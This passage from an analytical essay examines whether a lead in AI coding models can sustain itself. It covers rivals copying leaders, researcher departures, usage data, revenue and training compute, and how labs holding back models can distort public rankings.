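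Instead of copying the leader, a rival can use the leader's model for its own programming. An Anthropic spokesperson told Wired in August 2025 that OpenAI's engineers had done this before GPT-5 came out. Anthropic had just cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, saying that its terms ban customers from using the model to build competing services. OpenAI replied that testing rival systems was standard practice in the industry. The leader can therefore cut off a competitor's access to its public models, but only if it notices the use, and it loses a customer. It can more easily keep competitors from using models it has not released.

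Researchers who change labs also take knowledge with them. *Google DeepMind After the Merger* (2026), a blog post, describes researchers leaving Google DeepMind for other companies. Someone who has worked on a successful model knows which approaches failed, which published papers often leave out. Departures from the leading lab would therefore tend to narrow the gap, but researchers who leave a trailing lab, as Google was in coding, could widen it if they join the leader.

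To cancel the leader's research advantage, copying would have to gain a follower as many points a year as the advantage gains the leader. Suppose one lab leads by 4 points on Epoch AI's index, where the best score has risen by about 14 points a year. In the earlier example, if AI speeds up 30% of research, the leader's research is 2% faster, which adds 0.3 points a year. If AI speeds up 80% of research, the leader's is 11% faster, which adds 1.6 points, and if AI speeds up all of it, the leader's is 25% faster, which adds 3.5 points.

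Open-weight developers must also improve by about 14 points a year to stay 8 points behind. If a fifth of this, or 2.8 points, came from copying the leaders, copying alone would close about 35% of the gap each year. A rival that copied at the same rate would take 1.4 points a year off a 4-point lead. That would far exceed the leader's advantage in the first case and nearly cancel it in the second, but the lead would still grow in the third.

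The one-fifth figure is only an assumption, and a leading American lab may learn less from its closest rivals than an open-weight developer does. The example still shows that, with ordinary amounts of copying, AI would have to speed up nearly all of a lab's research before a better coding model produced a runaway lead. Google's October report describes a lab well short of that point.

### Usage data and revenue

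A lead in coding might also sustain itself through customers. When developers use a lab's coding agent, the lab can see which tasks the agent gets wrong and train its next model on them. In August 2025, Anthropic asked individual subscribers for permission to train on their chats and Claude Code sessions, partly to improve future models' coding (*Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, 2025). The change did not apply to business customers or developers using the API, so it left out much of Claude's professional use.

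Past leads in usage have not kept labs ahead on benchmarks. In 2025 far more developers had used OpenAI's models than Anthropic's, but Anthropic held first place on SWE-bench Verified for most of the year. Chatbot conversations may be less useful for training than full sessions with a coding agent, where a test shows whether the code worked. If so, Claude Code's large market share since early 2026 would be a better test of the argument that usage helps a lab stay ahead. Anthropic lost first place on Terminal-Bench in September, which is one result against that argument.

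Revenue is the other commercial route, because it pays for chips and data centres, but more money doesn't guarantee a lead. Epoch AI's estimates, which it labels speculative, suggest that xAI used about 7.5 times as much computation to train Grok 4 in 2025 as OpenAI used for GPT-5. Grok 4 came out a month earlier and scored 2.6 points lower. About six months after GPT-5's release, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came within two points of its score with less than a tenth of its estimated training computation.

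Labs can also pay for computing power with revenue from outside coding. Google, for example, can draw on its search and advertising business. *DeepMind主管 AI已助自身改良* (羅, 2026) reports that Kavukcuoglu believes Google stays competitive partly by designing its own chips, building its own data centres and putting its models into its own products. His argument also points to a lasting advantage, but for a company that has rarely led in coding. Even Google can't buy unlimited capacity. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told analysts that the company would remain "supply constrained" throughout 2026, according to *Google DeepMind After the Merger*.

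The leader, Anthropic, spends some of its revenue on renting computing power from Google, so Claude's success helps fund the company that makes Gemini. FutureSearch estimates a 59% chance that Anthropic's spending on Google Cloud will exceed Gemini's revenue before 2028. The rental also means that Anthropic and Google run partly on the same hardware, which makes it harder for either to gain a lasting lead through better chips.

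### What launch dates can hide

All of this evidence concerns public models, but a lab's researchers can use a model long before customers can. The waits for o3 (117 days) and for a public equivalent of Claude Mythos Preview (63 days) were longer than the typical lead on SWE-bench Verified or on Epoch AI's index. Google's Argon became generally available only 13 days after *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced it on 30 September as "rolling out soon".

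Launch dates also suggest that labs respond to one another. Three of Anthropic's five record-setting launches on SWE-bench Verified in 2025 came within a week of one of OpenAI's five. If the dates had been independent, there would typically have been one such pairing, and the chance of three or more would have been only about one in 20. Launches were again close together in November 2026, when Google released Gemini 4 Neon, a model aimed at complex programming, the day after GPT-6.2 Astra came out.

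Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 came out two days apart, which is too little time for a lab to train a new model in response. One lab may have held a finished model until its rival released its own, or cut testing short to release sooner. Releases could also fall close together because companies tend to avoid launching during the year-end holidays. The dates alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is correct.

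Public rankings of labs can be misleading when a lab holds a model back. Suppose lab A finishes its best model in January but waits until April to release it, while lab B finishes a slightly weaker one in March and releases it immediately. The public sees B take the lead in March and A retake it in April, although A was ahead throughout. If A releases its model in January while B is still testing a better one, A appears to lead but is behind.

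The research loop depends on the models that labs use internally. A lab that withholds a strong coding model from customers can still use it to write code and run experiments, while rivals cannot buy access to it or train on its outputs. Longer delays before release would therefore weaken two of the main ways followers catch up. To measure this effect, outsiders would need to know when each lab's engineers began using a model, but labs seldom publish those dates.
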